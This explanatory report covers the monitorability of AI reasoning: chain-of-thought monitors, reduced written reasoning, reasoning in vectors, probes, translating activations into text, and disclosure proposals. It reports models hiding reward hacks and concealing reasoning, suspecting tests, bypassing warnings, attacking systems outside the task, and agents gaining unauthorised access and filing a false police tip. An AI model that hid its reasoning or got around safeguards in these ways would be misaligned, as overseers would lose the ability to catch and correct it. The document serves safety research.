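Overseers could lose sight of a model's reasoning even if no company switches to vectors. A model that reasons in ordinary English can also write less of it, or leave out the part that matters. This would weaken a common safeguard. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one AI model watch another by reading its actions and its reasoning text. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government research organisation.)

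### The case for reading the chain of thought

Korbak and colleagues, a large group from AI companies, nonprofits and UK AISI, argued in 2025 that a standard transformer has to write down intermediate results when a task is hard enough. People can normally understand what the model writes because it learned to write from human text. They therefore concluded that a model planning something both harmful and difficult would have to do some of the planning where overseers could read it.

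On easier tasks, a model often writes its reasoning down even though it doesn't need to. This habit is a weaker safeguard than the need to write, because the next round of training could remove it, while the need lasts until the model can do more within a single run. Korbak and colleagues warned that both the habit and the need might be fragile, and recommended reading chains of thought as a supplement to other safety methods.

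Reading a model's reasoning can make it much easier to catch misbehaviour. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the rate at which monitors caught GPT-5 doing unauthorised side tasks was over 50 percentage points higher when they could read its reasoning. The benefit was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and monitors often caught the model without reading them.

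### Text that causes the answer and text that accompanies it

Suppose a model works through the halving and tripling problem and writes down its result every few steps. If someone changes one of those numbers, the final answer will probably change too, because the model continues from the altered number, so the text helps cause the answer. But if the same model explains why Paris is the capital of France, deleting the explanation wouldn't change the answer, which was already in the model's weights.

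A model's written reasoning can be unrelated to its task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example in which Astra received a trivia question and an instruction to think about anything but the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

A model's written reasoning can mislead a reader who wrongly assumes that it produced the answer. In one of OpenAI's tests, which used health queries, researchers added something to the question that shifted Astra's answers. In its reasoning, Astra justified those answers on grounds that seemed independent of the addition, so a reader would have had trouble detecting the addition's influence.

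Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) argues that overseers mostly need monitorability rather than faithfulness. Monitorability is how well they can identify particular aspects of what the model does, such as whether it will cause harm. For example, a model might misdescribe how it multiplied two numbers but still write plainly that it intends to cheat on a test.

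### How researchers score monitorability

*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a paper OpenAI published in December 2025, presents three types of tests. In each, one model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. Researchers then compare the monitor's answer with what happened.

| Type | What researchers set up | What the monitor has to work out |
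|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change the task, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change influenced the answer |
| Process | They choose a problem with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs certain theorems | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | They choose a task whose result they can check reliably, such as whether code cheats | Whether the result has that property |

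The score, called g-mean², is

true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases it clears.

For example, suppose a coding agent cheats on 80 of 200 tasks and is honest on the other 120. A monitor reads its reasoning and flags 64 of the cheating runs and 12 of the honest ones. The true positive rate is 64/80 = 0.8, the true negative rate is 108/120 = 0.9, and the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged every run would score 1 × 0 = 0, and so would one that flagged none. Flagging half the runs at random would score 0.25 on average.

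Now suppose a new version of the agent cheats just as often but writes less about it, so the monitor catches only 32 of the 80 cases. The score halves to 0.36, although the agent behaves no worse.

A monitor can score well and still raise too many false alarms to be usable, because the formula doesn't account for how rare misbehaviour is. If the original agent cheated on 50 of 50,000 tasks, the same monitor would catch 40 of the 50 but raise about 5,000 false alarms.

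Intervention tests are particularly noisy because a model's answers vary from run to run, so an answer may change even if the hint had no effect. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the test data along with a filter that makes the estimates less sensitive to this noise.

### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran these tests on GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in September 2026 and compared it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also served as the monitor. The results, averaged over the tests, depended on what the monitor could see.

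| What the monitor sees besides the task | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap for long reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline in the first row came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. At the medium reasoning setting, Astra wrote much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored lower on almost every test. When OpenAI compared long chains of similar length, the gap mostly disappeared in three tests. In two others, including the health queries above, Astra remained harder to monitor however much it wrote.

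The models' word choice mattered too. On coding tasks with no honest solution, Astra often described its workaround as a normal way of dividing code into modules, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI notes that Astra's wording isn't necessarily deliberate concealment.

The improvement in the second row is smaller than it looks. In two tests, Astra's final answers did acknowledge more often what had influenced them. But in another, Astra scored higher only because it covered up a violation less effectively, and in two more, the difference came mainly from the monitor misjudging GPT-5.6 Sol.

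OpenAI also measures controllability, which is how often a model follows an instruction about its reasoning text, such as to use only lowercase letters. Following such an instruction is harmless in itself, but a model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to make it misleading. By March 2026, OpenAI had tested 13 models, and none followed these instructions more than 15.4% of the time. Some detected that they were breaking the instruction but continued to do so.

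In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra obeyed instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. In UK AISI's own test, whose results OpenAI published, Astra obeyed 93% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. Control weakens as the reasoning gets longer.

Astra may not be the first model with this ability. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), the older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody noticed when Google released it, because the test didn't exist yet. So controllability doesn't simply rise with each generation, and how a company trains its models probably affects it.

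Newer models generally avoided monitoring more often than older ones when testers pushed them to. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text.

UK AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than its predecessors and uses more phrases whose meaning is unclear, although people can generally still follow its reasoning. People outside the company usually see only summaries of that reasoning, and on long simulated cybersecurity tasks up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

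### Problems solved without written working

Researchers use "no-CoT capability" to mean how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. It shows where the argument of Korbak and colleagues stops applying, because a model doesn't need to write anything an overseer could read to solve problems below that level of difficulty.

What models can do without written reasoning is also usually measured as a time horizon, meaning how long the problems they can solve would take a human. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. Over that period, the horizon doubled about once a year and reached roughly three minutes.

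UK AISI uses competition mathematics instead. It published estimates for Astra in OpenAI's system card in September, and again in December in the report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The December figures below come from a Chinese press account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

| Estimate | Problems | Earlier models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
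| Redwood Research | 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other fields | About 3 minutes (GPT-5.5) | Not tested |
| UK AISI, September | Competition mathematics | 3.6 minutes (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 30.9 minutes |
| UK AISI, December | Competition mathematics | At most about 6 minutes | About 40 minutes |

The September estimates differ by a factor of 8.6, or slightly more than three doublings. At the pace Redwood Research found, one doubling per year, that would be about three years of progress.

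The estimates are rough. UK AISI says that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. A 40-minute horizon also doesn't mean that Astra does 40 minutes' worth of human thinking in one run, because a student may spend most of that time on false starts while the model recognises the right method at once. And skill at competition problems may be weak evidence of the ability to plan a long deception, which depends on how people and computers respond along the way.

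Still, the change is too large to dismiss. OpenAI saw the same pattern in its own tests, including tasks that require an immediate number, where a model can't write out its working in the answer or a tool call instead. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers turn Astra's reasoning off completely, but the result is relevant to ordinary use because Astra sometimes writes no reasoning even when it is free to.

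In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 interviews with experts to assess how oversight of AI might change (*Loss of Oversight*). In a personal comment on that report, Taylor called oversight at the time "Not great, not terrible" and thought that people could usually catch a model that misbehaved deliberately. By December, Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

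### Why is the reasoning becoming harder to read?

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looks at different stages of a model's development, using no-CoT capability and controllability as stand-ins for monitorability.

| Change in development | What can increase |
|---|---|
| Better text prediction in pre-training | No-CoT capability |
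| Some changes of architecture | No-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Controllability |
| Training on text that models generated | Controllability |

OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect because a model may be able to hide its reasoning but never do so. It still concludes that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

**General ability.** Developers measure text prediction with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

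perplexity = exp(average of −ln *P*(correct token))

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and pre-training is largely an effort to reduce it.

A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can consistently do more without written reasoning. A plausible reason is that many texts state a problem and then give the answer with no working, so a model that can work out the answer in one run predicts the next token better. If this is right, developers can't easily avoid the effect, because it comes from the same training that makes models useful.

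Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports its estimate that an internal OpenAI model can do tasks that take people 25 minutes (range 15 to 50), and that the trend would reach an hour by 2027. The post also checks the relationship in 25 open-weight models. Outsiders can't always switch off a model's reasoning, so the post excludes Claude models that reasoned on more than 10% of samples. The models it compares differ in many other ways too, so the correlation can't show how much of the effect comes from perplexity alone.

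**Architecture.** Much of the early alarm about Astra concerned its reported use of looping. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the report, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

The perplexity data give some support to the view that architecture matters. OpenAI's trend line includes Astra, which makes Astra look normal. Barlark reports that when draganover fitted the line only to earlier models, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another. Better text prediction alone would not explain results so far from the line. But the models also differ in other ways, including their training data, so looping may not account for the whole excess.

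Architecture probably doesn't explain Astra's control over its reasoning text. OpenAI is "quite confident" of this, and found that this control increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which it had not seen in earlier models. The increase correlated with the rise in Astra's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. The two may be linked because a model that doesn't need its reasoning text to find the answer can write whatever the instruction asks for. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released Astra.

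A developer can also directly make a model's reasoning harder to monitor by rewarding or punishing what the model writes in its chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing that it will cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating without saying so.

Google found this in an existing small training run that was not part of any product. Cheng quotes the results from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card. The run applied pressure to the model's thoughts, and the researchers looked for reward hacking, or earning a reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in its thoughts fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

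If there had been 100 hacks at the start and the number had risen by the same 26%, silent hacks would have gone from about 11 to 46. Those the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, so someone who read only the thoughts would have seen a slight improvement.

In a comparable run, after Google hid the model's thoughts, the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate. This comparison makes Google's result the clearest evidence here that a particular training choice causes a model to stop mentioning its hacks, though the result comes from only a small run.

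Training pressure on a model's reasoning doesn't always do measurable damage. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant pressure of this kind affected Astra, so avoiding such pressure may not be enough to keep reasoning readable.

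### Better behaviour, or less visible misbehaviour?

OpenAI has responded to concerns about Astra by saying that the model is harder to monitor but also needs less monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's alignment tests.

Part of the evidence comes from a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks taken from OpenAI staff. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. But the monitor judged the runs by their chains of thought, so if Astra writes less about what it is doing, some of the improvement could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

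Tests of what a model does are less affected by this problem, and Astra does better on them too. When a warning blocked it from finishing a task, Astra tried to get around the warning in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On very hard cybersecurity problems, researchers offered a shortcut that involved attacking a system outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

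UK AISI's results were less reassuring. In simulated cybersecurity tasks where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. After researchers ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, this fell to 2 of 500.

Models may also behave better when they think someone is testing them. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Leaving out the tasks where either model showed such signs hardly changed the comparison, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting. Apollo therefore considered the low rate of misbehaviour in its own tests weak evidence about Astra's alignment.

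Other companies' models also reason about being evaluated. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and Google DeepMind has acknowledged that this model is harder to monitor than earlier versions.

Researchers know about these suspicions mainly because the models wrote them down. If a future model recognises a test but doesn't write that down, researchers will no longer be able to correct for this by excluding the runs that mention testing. Less readable reasoning would then make it harder to confirm that a model is well behaved, as well as to catch one that isn't.

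UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* is more pessimistic, and gives a very high chance that within a year companies will no longer be able to rely on monitoring as they do now. OpenAI expects that if monitorability declines in the next generations as it did with Astra, it would soon be much less confident that its current monitoring systems could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

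## What could preserve or replace readable reasoning?

Developers can respond to the decline in monitorability by training models to write more informative reasoning, or by reading the vectors inside the network. They can also limit designs that let models do more reasoning without writing it down, or at least tell outsiders about those designs. A company could do all of these at once.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

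Ordinary training rewards only the answer, so details that matter only to a monitor can drop out of the reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* adds a training stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's output beyond what the prompt provides (conditional mutual information).

The model attempts each prompt several times, and each attempt consists of some reasoning and an output. Software calculates how probable the output is after its own reasoning, and how probable the same output would be after the reasoning from each attempt:

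reward = [log P(output, given its own reasoning) − log(average of P(output, given each attempt's reasoning))] / output length

Suppose a coding agent makes four attempts at a bug and cheats in one by hard-coding the expected test results. If it states this plan in its reasoning, the cheating code might have a probability of 0.8 given that reasoning, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 given the reasoning from the other three attempts. The average is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.3) = 0.98. If the agent had written only "I'll fix the bug now", the code might be equally probable given any of the four pieces of reasoning, and the reward would be zero.

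The researchers cap the reward so that the most informative quarter of attempts all earn the same amount, which focuses training on the least informative ones. Training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular one.

A model could still earn the reward with a private code, for example by writing "certainly" before it cheats and "of course" before it doesn't. To discourage this, the training penalises the model if its outputs after a given piece of reasoning drift too far from what the original model would have produced. The original model didn't treat "certainly" as a plan to cheat, so a model that adopted the code would be penalised. But the penalty would also help preserve any private code that the original model already had.

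The main tests used models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor.

| Test model | What had made it harder to monitor | Before the new training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, writing code | Training against a monitor | Monitor caught 1.4% of cheating | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, customer service | Training on documents about monitoring | Monitor caught 39.5% of deceptive answers | 93.1% |
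| GPT-OSS-120B, science questions | Rewards for short reasoning | Reasoning scored 3.48 out of 4 (3.79 originally) | About 3.66 |

The coding model also cheated less, in 26.6% of attempts instead of 86.3%. Out of 1,000 attempts, undetected cheating would fall from about 851 cases to 167, mostly because there was less cheating to detect. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model just for writing more, until its reasoning reached about the same length, raised the share of cheating caught to only 3.9%. On the science questions, though, rewarding length was competitive.

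The method also helped a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that nobody had tampered with. A monitor that read part of its reasoning predicted whether the answer would be safe 5 to 11 percentage points more accurately, averaged over safe and unsafe cases. The researchers found that some models pasted their answers into their reasoning, but removing the pasted answers hardly changed the monitorability scores.

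### Would this help a model that doesn't need to write?

The reward is limited mathematically because reasoning can't provide more information about the output than the prompt leaves uncertain. If a model always cheats on a certain task with the same code, its output never varies and the reward is zero whatever reasoning it writes, so the training doesn't encourage it to mention the cheating. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that some mutual information between reasoning and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, since a monitor may fail to extract that information.

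The method looks more promising if the model's behaviour varies. A model that cheats in half of its attempts would get more reward by writing down whether it will cheat in the current one, even if it had already decided in its vectors. The text would then report the decision rather than help the model reach it, but a report is enough for a monitor.

This would get models back into the habit of writing out their reasoning, but they still wouldn't need to. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion, especially as models get better at solving problems without written steps. It also notes that Google's Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed. The tested models were much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so the results provide little evidence about a model that can do half an hour's competition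 mathematics without writing out the steps.

*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes training a model to stop partway through its layers when the next token is easy to predict, which would restore some of the need to write out its reasoning. If a 60-layer model stopped after 20 layers on such tokens, it would have less computation available to work on something else while writing filler. The expected gain in monitorability is still a prediction.

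Developers may also be able to preserve some monitorability through their choice of ordinary training data. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* finds that reasoning sometimes becomes more monitorable early in reinforcement learning on checkable problems, but this depends strongly on the data. Diverse problems and instruction-following examples were important.

### Probes

If the text doesn't contain the relevant reasoning, overseers can look for it in the vectors. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that answers one question about a vector:

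P(yes) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is a vector from inside the model, *w* is a list of trained weights of the same length, *b* is a single trained number, and σ turns the result into a probability. To build a probe, researchers collect runs for which they know the answer, such as whether the model was lying, and record the model's vectors. They then adjust *w* and *b* until the probe separates the two groups. A probe for vectors of 8,192 numbers needs only 8,193 trained numbers, so it can check every token with very little compute.

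A probe detects only the property its trainers chose, and training it requires labelled examples. Overseers can create plenty of examples of a model taking a hint, but they have far fewer of a capable model secretly planning something serious, and they may not know which runs contain them.

### Written and latent reasoning compared

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested how much worse monitors perform when a model reasons in vectors instead of text. It compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. One wrote out its reasoning, and two others, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in a short series of vectors, much as Coconut does.

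The researchers added a hint to each question, such as a user's remark, "I think the answer is 1020". Monitors had to work out whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The researchers used only correct hints, because a monitor could spot a model copying a wrong hint just by looking at the answer. Some versions of the model ignored the hints, so the researchers trained all of them to rely on hints.

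One kind of monitor was a language model trained to read text. For the versions that reasoned in vectors, it was given a rough translation from the logit lens, which finds the tokens each vector would favour if it were the network's last. The other kind was a probe on the vectors at the final answer. The scores below give the probability that a monitor ranks a random case of hint use above a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Each cell shows first the score on familiar data, calculated from the published changes, and then the score on a new dataset.

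| How the model reasons | Mathematics, text | Mathematics, probe | General questions, text | General questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes its steps | 0.92, then 0.89 | 0.91, then 0.91 | 0.68, then 0.64 | 0.81, then 0.76 |
| Vectors (CODI) | 0.89, then 0.83 | 0.90, then 0.87 | 0.77, then 0.63 | 0.91, then 0.74 |
| Vectors (SIM-CoT) | 0.89, then 0.79 | 0.90, then 0.85 | 0.77, then 0.57 | 0.78, then 0.53 |

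On familiar data, vector reasoning was about as easy to monitor as written reasoning, and sometimes easier. Monitoring written reasoning worked well in mathematics because the model's answer conflicted with its last calculation in 79% of cases where it relied on a hint, compared with 4% of other cases. Hint use was harder to detect from written reasoning on general questions, where almost any answer can be given a plausible argument.

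The new datasets are the more important test, because overseers can rarely train a monitor on the exact situation that worries them. On these datasets, performance fell more for the monitors of vector reasoning, and on general questions the probe for SIM-CoT was barely better than guessing. On those questions, even SIM-CoT's own decoder, which was trained to turn each vector back into a written step, repeated an uninformative phrase that began with "People".

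Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model matter more than whether the reasoning is written. That holds for their setup, but hint use is a simple behaviour, and a probe that works on the answer may run too late to catch a plan. The vector reasoning was also short, and the experiment provides little evidence about thousands of latent steps or about memories that agents pass to each other as vectors.

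### Translating vectors into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need a question in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from three copies of the same model:

1. The target model stays frozen. It reads ordinary text, and software records a vector from one of its layers.
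2. The verbalizer receives this vector and writes a description of it.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector.
4. Software measures how close the new vector is to the original. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the verbalizer and reconstructor together to improve the match.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 completing a rhyming couplet. The autoencoder's description mentioned "rabbit", the line's last word, before Claude wrote the line.

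NLAs can also help reveal when a model suspects a test but doesn't write it down. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the NLA's descriptions showed signs of such suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in real conversations. The low rate in real conversations suggests that the descriptions don't simply refer to testing everywhere.

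Anthropic also trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, which led it to put chocolate in every recipe and ask for tips, among dozens of other odd behaviors. Auditors with an NLA identified the motive in only 12–15% of attempts without seeing the data that had instilled it, but with other tools they succeeded less than 3% of the time.

The method is expensive too. If the verbalizer writes 300 tokens about each vector, translating one layer's vectors for a 10,000-token transcript takes 3 million tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's output price, that would cost $60, compared with 20 cents for writing the transcript. A practical system might use probes that need little compute to choose which moments to translate.

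### How can anyone check a translation?

NLA descriptions sometimes contain false details. One included a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text Claude had read. People can catch such mistakes by checking the text, but they can't check a statement about Claude's intentions that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them with other methods.

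A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a private code. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. NLAs normally start from another model's guesses about what the vectors mean, but some in this test started from deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. After training, 99.3% of the statements from these NLAs were still implausible, yet they reconstructed the vectors almost as accurately as normal ones. The share of plausible statements from the normal NLAs also fell during training, from 21% to 7.6%.

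Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the opposite trend in three Claude models, whose descriptions became more informative during training. Larger models may simply be better translators. But the Qwen result shows that developers can't use the reconstruction score to distinguish a sound NLA from a useless one, so they need separate tests before they rely on an NLA.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) presents a way to translate vectors into text that people can check more directly. A trained model writes example passages that should produce a similar vector in the target model, rather than a description of the vector. Anyone with access to the target model can run it on the passages and measure the similarity. Feng's method reconstructed vectors better than an NLA did. The check shows whether the passages match the vector, but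 people still have to work out what the passages have in common and whether the target model is acting on it.

Using these tools in training creates another danger. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions would teach it to satisfy the reader. Punishing a model for writing that it will cheat creates the same problem.

### What Anthropic expects from these tools

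In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team explained why it now concentrates on safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

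Meanwhile, the need is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning, so the trend isn't confined to OpenAI. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move towards practical problems that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier.

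Some researchers still pursue the larger goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if that is right, an overseer who understood each neuron wouldn't immediately know what billions of them were doing together during a long task.

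### Redwood Research's disclosure proposal

Outsiders can't judge any of this well without knowing how a company's models work. A few days after the first reports about Astra's architecture, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what AI companies should disclose. It does not call for banning any design.

Redwood Research proposes that companies regularly report their models' opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes that are never released. Redwood wants prototypes included partly because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built products on it. Companies should also disclose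 whether agents communicate in vectors, store shared memories as vectors or exchange parts of their KV caches.

Independent experts would review the evidence on monitorability about every six months, and perhaps whenever a new design greatly increases depth. They would see unredacted results and run their own experiments. In one type of test, a model does an ordinary task while trying to complete a forbidden side task unnoticed. The testers first simply tell the model to avoid getting caught, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to hide the side task. A design is more worrying if a model needs little of this help to go unnoticed.

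Each company would also publish a policy stating which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show such a design is safe to monitor, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood Research would like companies to reveal roughly how much of their research goes into these designs.

### Secrets, imperfect measures and lost performance

Companies may object that their architectures are trade secrets. Redwood Research replies that verifiers could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements, without seeing the design. A company could also publish its model's depth as a multiple of an openly available model's depth. Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 is similar, but GPT-4 isn't openly available and no outsider has verified the ratio. Redwood Research accepts that companies would still have to share some intellectual property, but argues that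 the public interest justifies it.

Opaque serial depth is also an imperfect measure. Agents that exchange parts of their KV caches could communicate without readable text while adding little depth, and a harmless calculation can add a lot. The proposal therefore supplements depth with other evidence, such as whether a new design improves a model's unwritten reasoning more than its general ability. If both rise together as they have in the past, the design probably isn't the cause. This comparison would help with Astra, where outsiders can't tell how much of the change comes from architecture.

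The loss in performance is a harder objection to answer because estimates of its size differ widely. SMELT estimates that looping saves 6.8–18% of training compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, a company that gave up looping would then be about two to six weeks behind. The higher estimates of 50–90% would put it 5 to 17 months behind. A few weeks' delay seems reasonable in exchange for readable reasoning, but few companies would accept a year's delay unless their rivals did too. Giving up looping also wouldn't stop ordinary models from getting better at unwritten reasoning.

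### Who should decide how fast to go?

Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers in 2025 to evaluate and report monitorability. Constantin reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that the EU's code of practice turns this request into a filing to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. This informs one regulator about the problem, but Redwood Research wants the main findings to be public so that outside scientists can dispute them.

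In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how far developers can trust their monitoring. Beyond disclosure, he wants binding safety standards that a developer must meet before it continues. Auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce them. He also hopes to make chains of thought more monitorable and to train monitors that can examine the network's internals.

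Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to build smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI systems. But he thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist. His company released Astra after measuring a decline in its monitorability, which may best illustrate why he doesn't want to rely on companies acting alone.

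Rumours can make the competition worse. According to the commentary *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Pachocki hurried to correct misunderstandings about Astra's leaked design because they could have set off a race to the bottom on monitorability. If a rival believes OpenAI has abandoned readable reasoning, it has a reason to do the same. Verified figures would make a false belief of this kind less likely, but they could also confirm a rival's fears.

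In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that scrutiny must not be sacrificed for better capabilities. They begin with incidents from 2026. OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and at OpenAI itself. Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a police department.

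Logs can show what an agent did in such a case, but Lindsey notes that investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. If the model wrote its reasoning down, the company can give the text to a court or an outside investigator. If the reasoning exists only in vectors, investigators need the weights and specialised tools to interpret it, and the company under investigation usually controls both.

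## How can changes learned after release be inspected, tested and undone?

When an agent does harm, the cause may be something it learned after release. Investigators then have to find what it learned, work out where it came from and remove it. This is easier if the lesson is stored in a text file than in the weights, though a text file helps only if someone reads it.

### One false lesson in two systems

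Suppose the invoicing agent runs its script for checking totals while the exchange-rate service is down, and the script reports an error. The agent skips the check. The invoices happen to be right, and the developer is pleased to get them on time. The agent learns the wrong lesson, that a failed check is a false alarm and it can carry on. One system saves the lesson as a line in a memory file. Another trains an adapter on a month of sessions, including this one. Some weeks later, the agent skips the check again and sends out wrong invoices.

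| | Lesson in a memory file | Lesson in an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding it** | Search the file for "check" | Test the agent on failed checks, or analyse the adapter's numbers |
| **Tracing it** | Read the session that the note links to | Search a month of sessions, or retrain without the suspect ones and compare |
| **Removing it** | Delete the note and anything built from it | Delete the whole adapter, or train a new one without that session |
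| **Checking for remaining effects** | Repeat the job with and without the note | Test widely, because training may have changed other behaviour |

Even a lesson stored in the memory file can be hard to undo. Deleting the note may leave the lesson in a later summary as "checks are often unreliable". If the agent has also edited the script so that it no longer stops at an error, deleting the note won't repair the script.

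The developer can test whether the note caused the wrong invoices by running the same job with and without it. *DriftGuard* (2026) presents software that makes a similar check while the agent works, estimating how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in behaviour.

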